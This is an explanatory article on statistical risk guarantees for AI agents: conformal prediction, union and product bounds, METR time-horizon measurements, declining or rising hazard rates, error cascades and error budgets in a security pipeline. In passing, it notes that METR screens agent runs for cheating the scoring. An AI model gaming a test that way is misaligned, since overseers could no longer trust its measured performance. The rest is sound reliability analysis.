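# Risk guarantees for single decisions and failure rates over long agent runs

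## From the risk of one decision to the risk of a whole run

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result of each to choose the next. Statisticians have developed methods that put a proven upper limit on how often such a program errs. Most of these methods come from prediction problems, such as labeling images or answering questions, in which each case is unrelated to the last. An agent's actions are related, because each one changes the situation in which the agent takes the next. A task can also take several thousand actions, any of which could go wrong, so even a low limit on the error rate per action can allow errors in most tasks. The limit alone does not determine how many tasks contain an error, because that also depends on whether errors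 are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many.

### Decisions, runs and failures

A decision is one choice of action during a task. A run is the complete sequence of an agent's actions on a task; many papers call it a trajectory or an episode. A per-decision guarantee is a proven upper limit on the chance, or the average rate, of error for a single decision. The run failure rate is the share of runs that contain a specified kind of failure.

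The kind of failure must be specified carefully, because an unfinished task, a wrong step and an irreversible harm are different events with different frequencies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model edit software. With the older model GPT-4, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, and 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Treating every wrong step as a failure would therefore count many runs that later recovered. Judging a run by how it ends can instead miss failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed runs on software and computer-use tasks.

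The calculations below count a run as failed if it contains at least one error. This suits irreversible harms, such as deleting the only copy of a database, but it is too strict for tasks that allow a second attempt.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

A language model can attach a probability to each action it is considering, but nothing ensures that the options it rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction works around this by returning a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses in advance.

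*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and a calibration set, a set of past decisions with known right answers that were not used in training. It also needs a score for how badly the model predicted each right answer, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

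Suppose the calibration set holds nine decisions, with these scores in increasing order: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90. The user accepts a miss in 20% of cases. If α is that tolerance and n is the number of calibration cases, the method takes the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60. An option then stays in the set if its score is at most 0.60, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 0.40.

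An agent can use the set to decide whether to act or ask: it acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a robot planner on this rule in *Robots That Ask For Help*. With the threshold given above, an agent that rates its three options at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 keeps only the first and acts. If the ratings are 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08, two options remain and it asks. It also asks at 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, because none remains.

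The 20% limit follows from counting the possible ranks of the new decision's right answer when its score is placed among the nine old ones. If all orders of the ten scores are equally likely, the new score has the same chance of landing at each rank. The set misses the right answer only when the new score comes ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. Because this argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, the miss rate stays at the level the user chose even if the model is poor. A poor model does produce larger sets, and so more questions.

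The argument requires the calibration and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes what the next can be. Data that drift over time are not exchangeable.

Stricter limits also require more data. A tolerance of one in a thousand requires at least 999 calibration decisions. With fewer, the position given by the formula is past the end of the list, so the method sets the threshold at infinity and keeps every option. An agent following the rule above would then ask about every choice it faced.

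The limit applies to how often the set omits the right option. It limits the agent's errors only if the person who answers always picks the right option when the set contains it, as Ren and colleagues assume. The limit also covers all decisions together, including those on which the agent asked for help. If the agent refers 75 of 100 decisions to a person and takes 25 alone, and the only errors are 20 of those 25, the 20% limit holds even though 80% of the agent's unaided decisions are wrong. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, treats the rate of misses separately from the rate at which a system hands cases to people, because a limit on misses does not limit handovers.

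Some errors come in degrees. An agent told to collect the relevant files may overlook one in ten of them, or half. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to such cases. Their procedure has an adjustable setting, λ, where higher values mean more caution, and a loss with a known maximum B. It picks the least cautious λ for which

(sum of the calibration losses at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

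The extra B is the largest possible loss, used for the new case because its actual loss is not yet known. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the new case is then at most α. If a miss has a loss of 1 and a hit has a loss of 0, the inequality allows a total calibration loss of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 for the nine decisions above. Allowing one miss among the nine gives a threshold of 0.60 again, so conformal prediction is a special case of conformal risk control.

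The proof requires that the loss never rise as λ becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. The condition is easy to meet when a more cautious λ means a larger answer set, but actions often violate it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protein that a cell either can or cannot produce, whatever setting the algorithm's designer prefers.

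### Averages and histories

Both methods give marginal guarantees, which hold on average over all cases and over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, not for the one they did draw. With nine calibration decisions and a 20% target, the threshold's true miss rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. More calibration data reduces this variation, to 1.3 points with a thousand decisions.

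The averaging over situations is harder to remove. An agent that errs on 0.1% of decisions in familiar software and 9.1% in unfamiliar software has an average error rate of 1% if one decision in ten is in unfamiliar software. A marginal guarantee of 1% holds for this agent, but it is of little use to anyone who gives the agent mostly unfamiliar work.

For an agent, the situation includes everything it has done so far in the run. A guarantee conditional on that history would limit the chance of error at the next step whatever had happened before, even if the agent had just made a mistake. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, an agent's next step in software tasks was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. An average over all steps would describe neither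 condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that some kinds of conditional guarantee are impossible without further assumptions. An agent's history is especially hard to condition on because it may include thousands of words of text not found in any earlier run.

### Adding risks and multiplying successes

Two formulas lead from decisions to runs. Number the decisions in a run from 1 to m, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be their chances of error. Count the errors in each run. A failed run has at least one and a clean run has none, so the average count per run cannot be smaller than the share of runs that fail. The average count is simply the sum of the separate chances, because averages add up whether or not the events influence each other. Hence

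P(run fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ.

The union bound limits the failure rate of a run of m decisions to at most m × α if every decision has a marginal guarantee of α. Errors in different steps don't have to be independent, and we don't need to know how they are related.

The other formula follows a run through time. To finish clean, an agent must get the first decision right, then the second after a correct first, then the third after two correct ones. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the hazard rates, where a hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Then

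P(run stays clean) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₘ).

This equality holds for every agent, with or without independence. If each hazard rate is at most α, the run failure rate is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. Li states both results in one theorem and calls the requirement on the hazard rates a "survival-conditional" guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than a limit for each separate history, because a hazard rate averages over all the histories that have had no errors up to that point. If hazard rates change during a run, a single error rate no longer describes the agent.

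A marginal guarantee does not bound the hazard rate, because it averages over all runs, while the hazard rate averages only over runs with no earlier error. In a ten-step task, for example, one misleading document might always appear, be equally likely to appear at any step, and always fool the agent. The error rate at each step is then 10%. But an agent that has made no error in the first nine steps is certain to meet the document at the tenth, so the hazard rate there is 100%. Every run fails, whereas the product formula with 10% at each step gives a run failure rate of 65%.

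Ordinary conformal prediction lets us multiply the guarantees for single decisions when the m new decisions are independent draws from the same source as the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that all m answer sets are then right with probability at least (1 − α)ᵐ, and that the probability approaches this value as the calibration set grows. They conclude that the user cannot do much better than the union bound. Their textbook also shows that when decisions arrive one at a time and the method adds each answered case to its calibration data before the next decision, the misses are independent of one another, assuming exchangeability and no tied scores.

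Neither result applies to the steps within a single run. Ren and colleagues point out that a robot's action at one step affects what it will see at later ones, so the later cases no longer come from the source that supplied the calibration data. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly states that, for language-model agents, better calibration of each step does not guarantee calibration of the run. Only the union bound is left for the steps of a single run, and it requires a per-decision limit that holds in the situations the agent brings about.

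### A thousand actions at 0.1% each

If an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and has an error rate of 0.1% per action, it will make about 10,000 errors over 10,000 runs, an average of one per run. The run failure rate depends on how those errors are distributed across the runs.

If errors are independent, a run of 1,000 decisions with a 0.1% error rate has no errors with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 63% of runs fail. If all errors fall in the same runs, 10 of every 10,000 runs contain 1,000 errors each and the rest contain none, so 0.1% of runs fail. If no run contains more than one error, every run contains exactly one, so all runs fail. The union bound gives 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which is exact in this last case but a thousand times too high when all errors fall in the same runs.

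The clustering that *Locating Hidden Failures* measured moves a run's risk of failure towards the lower end of the range. If its two error rates for software tasks, 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, held throughout a run of 50 steps, just under 5% of steps would be wrong on average and 78% of runs would contain an error. If errors were independent and had the same average rate, about 91% of runs would contain one, but those runs would have fewer errors each on average.

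*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it tests the same operations on software services both as separate tasks and in chains of up to 20 dependent operations. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate tasks. If errors were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-part chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark grades a chain only on its final result and on the earlier checks that later parts depend on, so other intermediate errors don't count. The paper attributes the rest to real competence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. It cautions that the departure from this baseline is not reassuring, because runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and researchers cannot yet predict which.

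Designers usually start with the run failure rate they can accept and work out how reliable each action has to be. For a failure rate of 1% over 5,000 actions, the union bound allows 0.01 / 5,000, or 2 errors per million actions. Assuming independence makes little difference at rates this low, raising the allowance only to 2.01 per million. If a designer could show that all errors fall in the same runs, an error rate of 1% per action would be enough. Tighter bounds can allow a higher error rate than the union bound does by accounting for some of this clustering, but they require data on which steps fail together.

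With an allowance of 2 in a million per decision, split conformal prediction needs 499,999 labelled decisions for calibration before it can exclude any option. If one instead treats the whole run as the unit and sets a 1% limit directly, the same rule needs 99 labelled runs. At 5,000 actions each, those runs contain 495,000 actions, only slightly fewer than before. The advantage of using whole runs is that runs on separately chosen tasks can be exchangeable, as the method assumes, even though the steps within each run are not.

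### Four promises

A limit of 0.1% can have at least four meanings. The table applies them to a deployment of 10,000 runs with 1,000 actions each.

| A limit of 0.1% on | What it allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| The error rate per decision | 10,000 errors on average, in anything from 10 runs to all of them |
| The chance of failure per run | 10 failed runs on average, each with any number of errors |
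| The long-run average of errors | About 10,000 errors, at any time and in any runs |
| The chance of failure over the whole deployment | No failure at all in 999 out of 1,000 such deployments |

The per-decision rate and the long-run average look alike in the table but rest on different assumptions. A per-decision guarantee limits the chance of error at each decision before the agent takes it, and it requires exchangeability or a similar assumption. A long-run guarantee limits only the share of errors over many decisions. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that achieves this for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. After each miss, the method raises its threshold a little so that the next answer set is larger, and after each hit it lowers the threshold by a much smaller amount. With scores between 0 and 1 and steps of size 0.1, the observed miss rate is guaranteed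 to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target after 11,000 decisions.

This certainty has two drawbacks: the method must learn the right answer after every decision, and it corrects errors only after they happen. With a fixed step size, the threshold also keeps swinging. Even on independent cases from a single source, the chance that the next set contains the right answer never stops swinging between values close to 0 and values close to 1. That may be tolerable for a weather forecast, but an agent with permission to delete files could meet the long-run target exactly while being almost certain to err at particular moments.

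A limit on the chance of failure per run protects each user who starts a task, but the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of tasks. At a failure rate of 1% per run, which already required an error rate of about 2 in a million per action, a company that completes 10,000 independent runs will see 100 failures on average. Whether that is acceptable again depends on the kind of failure. A hundred unfinished reports are a nuisance, but an operator who cannot tolerate even one irreversible harm needs a limit on the chance that it ever happens across all runs.

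Limits of that last kind exist for some quantities. The textbook describes a running test for whether incoming data are still exchangeable, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below α however long it runs. For the agent's own errors, the union bound guarantees less than a 0.1% chance of any failure across the table's 10,000 runs only if the error rate is below one in ten billion actions. Split conformal prediction would need almost ten billion labelled decisions before it could rule out a single option at that level.

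## Measured failure on long tasks: the METR time-horizon data

The error rates in the calculations so far were assumptions. The best-known measurements of how failure rates rise with task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It has tested dozens of language models on software tasks that take people from under two minutes to many hours.

In these data, a run fails if its result does not pass the task's automatic check. A run that deleted a user's files on the way to a correct answer would therefore count as a success, while one that stopped harmlessly at its time limit would count as a failure. The figures are useful here for showing how task failures build up with length, but they do not measure how often runs cause harm.

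### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

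METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then starts six independent runs of the agent on each task, looks for runs that cheated the scoring, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

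P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, each doubling of length halves the odds of success.

Horizons have grown quickly. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR had added longer tasks, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length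 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated, with too few tasks hard enough to tell the strongest models apart. Estimates for recent models are also noisier because the suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested different ways of treating the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but if the human times were systematically off by as much as people's times differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

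### Constant and declining hazard

A horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length, and an operator who needs 99% reliability needs a different point. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate other points from the 50% horizon. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, regardless of what came before. The product formula then gives a success rate that halves at regular intervals as tasks get longer, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 1.15% chance of failing in each minute of human work, or about 0.35% per action if it took 200 actions to do an hour's work.

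Ord compared this constant-hazard model with the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time. Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the first was about 0.25 of the second. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

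People did better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also suggested a less interesting explanation, that the human data pooled people of different ability.

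In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon h, the curve is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The shape parameter k is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls with progress, and above 1 if it rises. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of k as about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If k is 0.7, the hazard drops by 19% each time the elapsed human time doubles.

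Hamilton's result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all. He changed his mind because every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape estimates also changed little as models improved over the years. Better models had lower hazards throughout, but the hazards declined in much the same way.

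The shape matters most far from the 50% point. The table applies the formula to an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape k | 99% horizon | Success on ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 52 seconds | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 33 seconds | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 8.5 seconds | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | 3.1 seconds | 6.3% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.04 seconds | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon but a lower one on shorter tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes if the hazard were constant, but only on tasks of up to six minutes if it fell with a Weibull shape parameter of 0.7.

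The last row calls for caution because its 99% horizon is 0.04 seconds, far shorter than any task METR measured, even though its shape of 0.37 reproduces the human success rate at 12 hours. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them, explaining that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could then distort the result.

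### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR compares success on one set of tasks that take an hour with success on a different set that take two, rather than following runs from hour to hour. Zhao shows that we cannot tell from such a comparison whether the hazard falls within a task. Both of Ord's readings, however, treat the success rate on two-hour tasks as a measure of how many runs survive a second hour.

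Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its half-life is four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, and the hazard stays constant throughout each task. The agent completes 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. It completes 36% of two-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy. If we read these success rates as a survival curve, the agent would seem to lose 55% of its runs in the first hour and only 21% of the remainder in the second. The loss rate falls because most runs on hard tasks have already failed by the second hour, even though the agent is no more reliable on any given task.

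Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and demographers have long known the same effect in human populations, where the frail die first. Zhao shows that a METR curve with a slope of 0.8 can come from a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant or rises steeply (k = 2), given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. All three produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The curve sets only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. In a simulation with a constant hazard in every task, Zhao fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled results and got a shape of 0.53, further from 1 than any of Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

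Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard per human minute would look low in the 2-to-30-minute range even if the agent behaved no differently at that point in a task.

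### What repeated runs add

The mixture also occurs in practice. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations, because both runs face the same difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, which is also the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. The two numbers agree because, at a constant hazard, a second run adds exactly as much risk as a second hour. If the hazard fell within tasks, a second hour would add less risk than a second run, and the matching single task would be longer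 than two hours. Zhao's general result is

P(two runs both succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t).

With a shape of 0.7, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed as often as one run of a 2.7-hour task. With a shape of 2, the equivalent single task would be 1.4 hours long. The formula assumes that runs of a given task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

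Zhao applied it to two public releases of METR's runs. None of the main analyses found a falling hazard, and for the leading models several pointed to a rising one. A shared fault, such as a server problem, could give runs launched together the same outcome, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In that comparison, the whole confidence interval indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of the five leading models with enough data in the newer one. The finding is fragile, because when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

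Repeated runs matter more directly to users because agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts might always complete nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth, or it might have an independent 90% chance on every attempt at any task. The probability that it completes a randomly chosen task eight times out of eight is 90% in the first case and 43% in the second. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the share on which at least one succeeds.

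Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this consistency separately from accuracy. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores over tasks. A task that the agent always or never completes scores 1, a success rate of 50% scores 0, and a success rate of 90% scores 0.64. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured overall reliability by combining consistency with robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily.

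Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which publishes the results in more detail, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the site attributes to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. Agents coped well with technical faults such as failed tool calls, but some were sensitive to rewording of the instructions.

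These results seem to conflict with METR's data. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian that found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. The difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. METR's tasks range from trivial to far beyond most of the models' abilities, and an agent is bound to be consistent at both extremes. It is inconsistent on tasks near the limit of its ability. An operator who wants a low run failure rate therefore has to know which tasks those are, and an average over the whole suite does not identify them.

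### The first steps of a longer task

Even with repeated runs, estimating the hazard within tasks from success rates also requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's choice of tasks is a reason to doubt this. METR deliberately excludes long tasks that split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row would count as one-hour tasks. A task that takes a person two days may involve a larger program to read and more instructions to keep in mind from the first minute.

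The final outcomes of tasks can rarely show that this assumption is false. As long as success rates fall as tasks get longer, one can draw a single survival curve through the results and treat every short task as the start of a longer one, whatever happened in the early steps. Zhao proves this, then tests the assumption with tasks that can be checked at every step.

In these tasks, a language model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the next entries. A 48-step task begins with the same 24 calculations as its 24-step version. In the first experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, both versions of 100 such tasks and ran each version eight times. The first 24 steps were right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. The share of runs with an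 error in those steps rose from 13% to 28%.

Three further experiments gave the same result, including one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b. That model's rate of getting the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower in 96-step tasks than in 48-step tasks. Some of its long runs gave no readable answer, but the difference would still be at least 22.8 points if all of those runs were counted as correct.

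To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the longer lists but asked for only 24 results, and this accounted for most of the loss. Asking for more results made little further difference to Qwen3-8B but had a clear effect on gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (units of text) to the prompt, far too few to strain the model's memory. They also led Qwen3-8B to write about 40% more, so the extra errors may have come from looking up entries in a longer list or from the longer reasoning.

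The experiments also compared earlier and later steps of the same runs, which requires no assumption about shorter tasks. If the last 24 steps of a 48-step task were no riskier than the first 24, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would be at least the average of each task's squared success rate at step 24. In the first experiment, the share was 49.5 percentage points below that average. Risk therefore built up faster in the second half of at least some tasks, whereas under a falling hazard it would build up more slowly.

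These were arithmetic exercises without tools, on two open models, and they do not show that METR's longer tasks have harder beginnings. But they do show that a guarantee calibrated on short tasks can fail on longer ones. If someone had measured Qwen3-8B on 24-step tasks and guaranteed that at most 15% of runs would contain an error in those steps, the guarantee would have failed within the first 24 steps of the 48-step tasks. Short runs and the beginnings of long runs are not exchangeable just because their steps look alike. Zhao's remedy is to build tasks of different lengths with the same beginning and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, which adds little work for anyone who already repeats runs.

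### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier mistakes, as well as the length of the task, can make later steps harder, because the agent reads its own earlier work before each new step. In the measurements from the previous section, a wrong step was much more likely after another wrong step. Those measurements alone do not show that the first error caused the second, since a difficult task could cause both.

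Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a longer history. Their task required no planning or knowledge. At each turn the model received some words, looked up their values in a supplied list, and added them to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors, and compared accuracy at the same later turn. The model got the new step wrong more often when the history contained more errors, and length could not explain the difference because the histories were equally long.

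Larger models could carry out more steps, but errors in their history affected them no less. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, stayed about as accurate even when the history was full of mistakes. They can still lose accuracy on long tasks, however. Both models that did so in Zhao's experiments were reasoning models, and they failed on steps they could do correctly in a shorter task.

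In one of Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate over each block of six steps fell back to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. The fresh start shortened the lists and also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes helped. In practice, someone or something would have to verify the intermediate result before such a restart.

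### Recovery and decisive steps

If every error were final, agents with current error rates would almost always fail on long runs. With a 1% chance of error per step, 63% of 100-step runs would fail, and only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps would succeed. Agents do better partly because they can notice a mistake and undo it. For example, a programming agent that writes a faulty line may see a test fail and correct the line before it does any harm.

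Let e be the chance of an error at a step and r the chance that the agent repairs it before it affects the result. Only the errors that remain can cause a failure, so the effective error rate is

e(1 − r).

With a per-step error rate e of 1% and a repair rate r of 90%, the effective error rate is 0.1% per step. The failure rate over 100 steps falls from 63% to 10%. Over 1,000 steps, 63% of runs still fail, and the agent would have to repair 99.9% of its errors to complete 99% of them. Having several copies of a model vote on every step, as in the million-step task discussed later, can remove errors before they enter the run.

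METR's success rates already include recovery, because its automatic checks don't count mistakes that the agent later corrects. A hazard rate derived from them therefore corresponds to e(1 − r) rather than e. Two agents with the same horizon could make very different numbers of errors, which would matter if some errors cause harm that no later step can undo.

The formula treats e and r as fixed, but the evidence above suggests they are not. After an error, the next one may become more likely to occur and less likely to be repaired. Repairs also take extra steps, each with its own chance of error.

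Steps also differ in importance. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines agent runs on simulated airline and retail customer service and on software repair. It separates actions that change the environment, such as canceling a booking, from those that do not, such as looking one up. In the customer-service tests, each additional deviation in an environment-changing action lowered the odds of success by up to 92% for airlines and up to 96% for retail. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect. A 92% drop in the odds would reduce an 80% success rate to 24%. These figures come from a regression on recorded runs, so part of the association may arise because harder tasks produce both more deviations and more failures.

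If only a few steps are decisive, counting every step exaggerates the risk. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, of which 50 change the environment, and errors in the other 950 do no harm. If each of the 50 has a 1% chance of error and the agent repairs 90% of its errors, about 5% of runs fail. But the agent may reach that 90% mostly by repairing harmless mistakes, such as a search for the wrong file, while a sent payment or a deleted record is much harder to reverse. If it repairs only 20% of its errors in those 50 actions, 33% of runs fail.

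Cuadron Lafuente and colleagues built their safeguard around this difference. Only when an action would change the environment does the safeguard verify it and prompt the model to reconsider. The safeguard also clears old material from the model's context. With it, the success rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3 rose by a relative 28% on the airline tasks, 11% on the retail tasks and 7% on software repair.

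## A security pipeline whose steps were certified separately

The success rates that METR measures come with no guarantee about the next task. Li instead started with a guarantee for each step and worked out what it implies for the whole run, using a chain of two decisions that a network security team might automate. A language model first classifies a record of network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. For an attack, the same model, with extra training for that category, then decides which of four variants it is. Each step has its own conformal answer set, and a run fails if either set omits the right answer.

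The variant step runs once for every category left in the first answer set, so the pipeline doesn't drop the right category just because the model ranked another one higher.

### Splitting an error budget

To keep the run failure rate at or below 10%, Li uses the union bound and gives each step a budget of 5%. In a chain of m steps with a total budget of α, each step gets α/m.

A smaller budget means a larger answer set. In the earlier example with nine calibration decisions, cutting the budget from 20% to 10% raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90, so an option stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.10. An agent that rates its options at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 could act before, but now has to ask because two options stay in the set. Lengthening a chain shrinks every step's budget, so each step is likely to send more cases to people.

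Equal shares are convenient, but any shares that add up to α give the same guarantee. Li also tried 7% for one step and 3% for the other. Both answer sets contained the right answer in 92.3% of runs with equal shares, in 92.3% with the larger share on the first step, and in 91.8% with the larger share on the second. *TRAQ* (2023) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The system divides the error budget between the retriever and the language model, and uses data reserved for the search to find a good division.

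*CENTRY* (2026), a model for tracking the risks of an AI system over time, divides a total failure probability equally among three components of risk and all future steps, so each share becomes very small over many steps. If the total is 5% over 100 steps, each component is allowed a failure probability of 1 in 6,000 per step. The guarantee also requires the system's predicted probabilities to be accurate to within that amount. The paper recommends equal shares only when there is no good reason to favor one component or step.

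### Errors that fall on the same run

Adding up the budgets overstates the risk if both steps sometimes fail on the same run, because the sum counts that run twice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of the two steps, and let q be the share of runs in which both are wrong. Then

P(run fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q.

This is exact. With two error rates of 5%, the run failure rate is 10% if the errors never coincide, 9.75% if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide. Li relates the overlap q to the correlation ρ between the errors:

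q = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0.30, about the average in Li's tests, gives an overlap of 1.7% and a run failure rate of 8.3%.

With three steps, adding the error rates and subtracting the overlap of every pair gives too low a failure rate if some runs defeat all three steps. Suppose 3% of runs defeat all three, and each step also fails alone on another 2%. Each step then fails on 5% of runs, and the true failure rate is 3% + 3 × 2% = 9%. Each of the three pairs has an overlap of 3%, so subtracting all three overlaps from the 15% total gives 6%. Adding the error rates counts a run with three errors three times, and subtracting the overlaps removes it three times, so it isn't counted at all.

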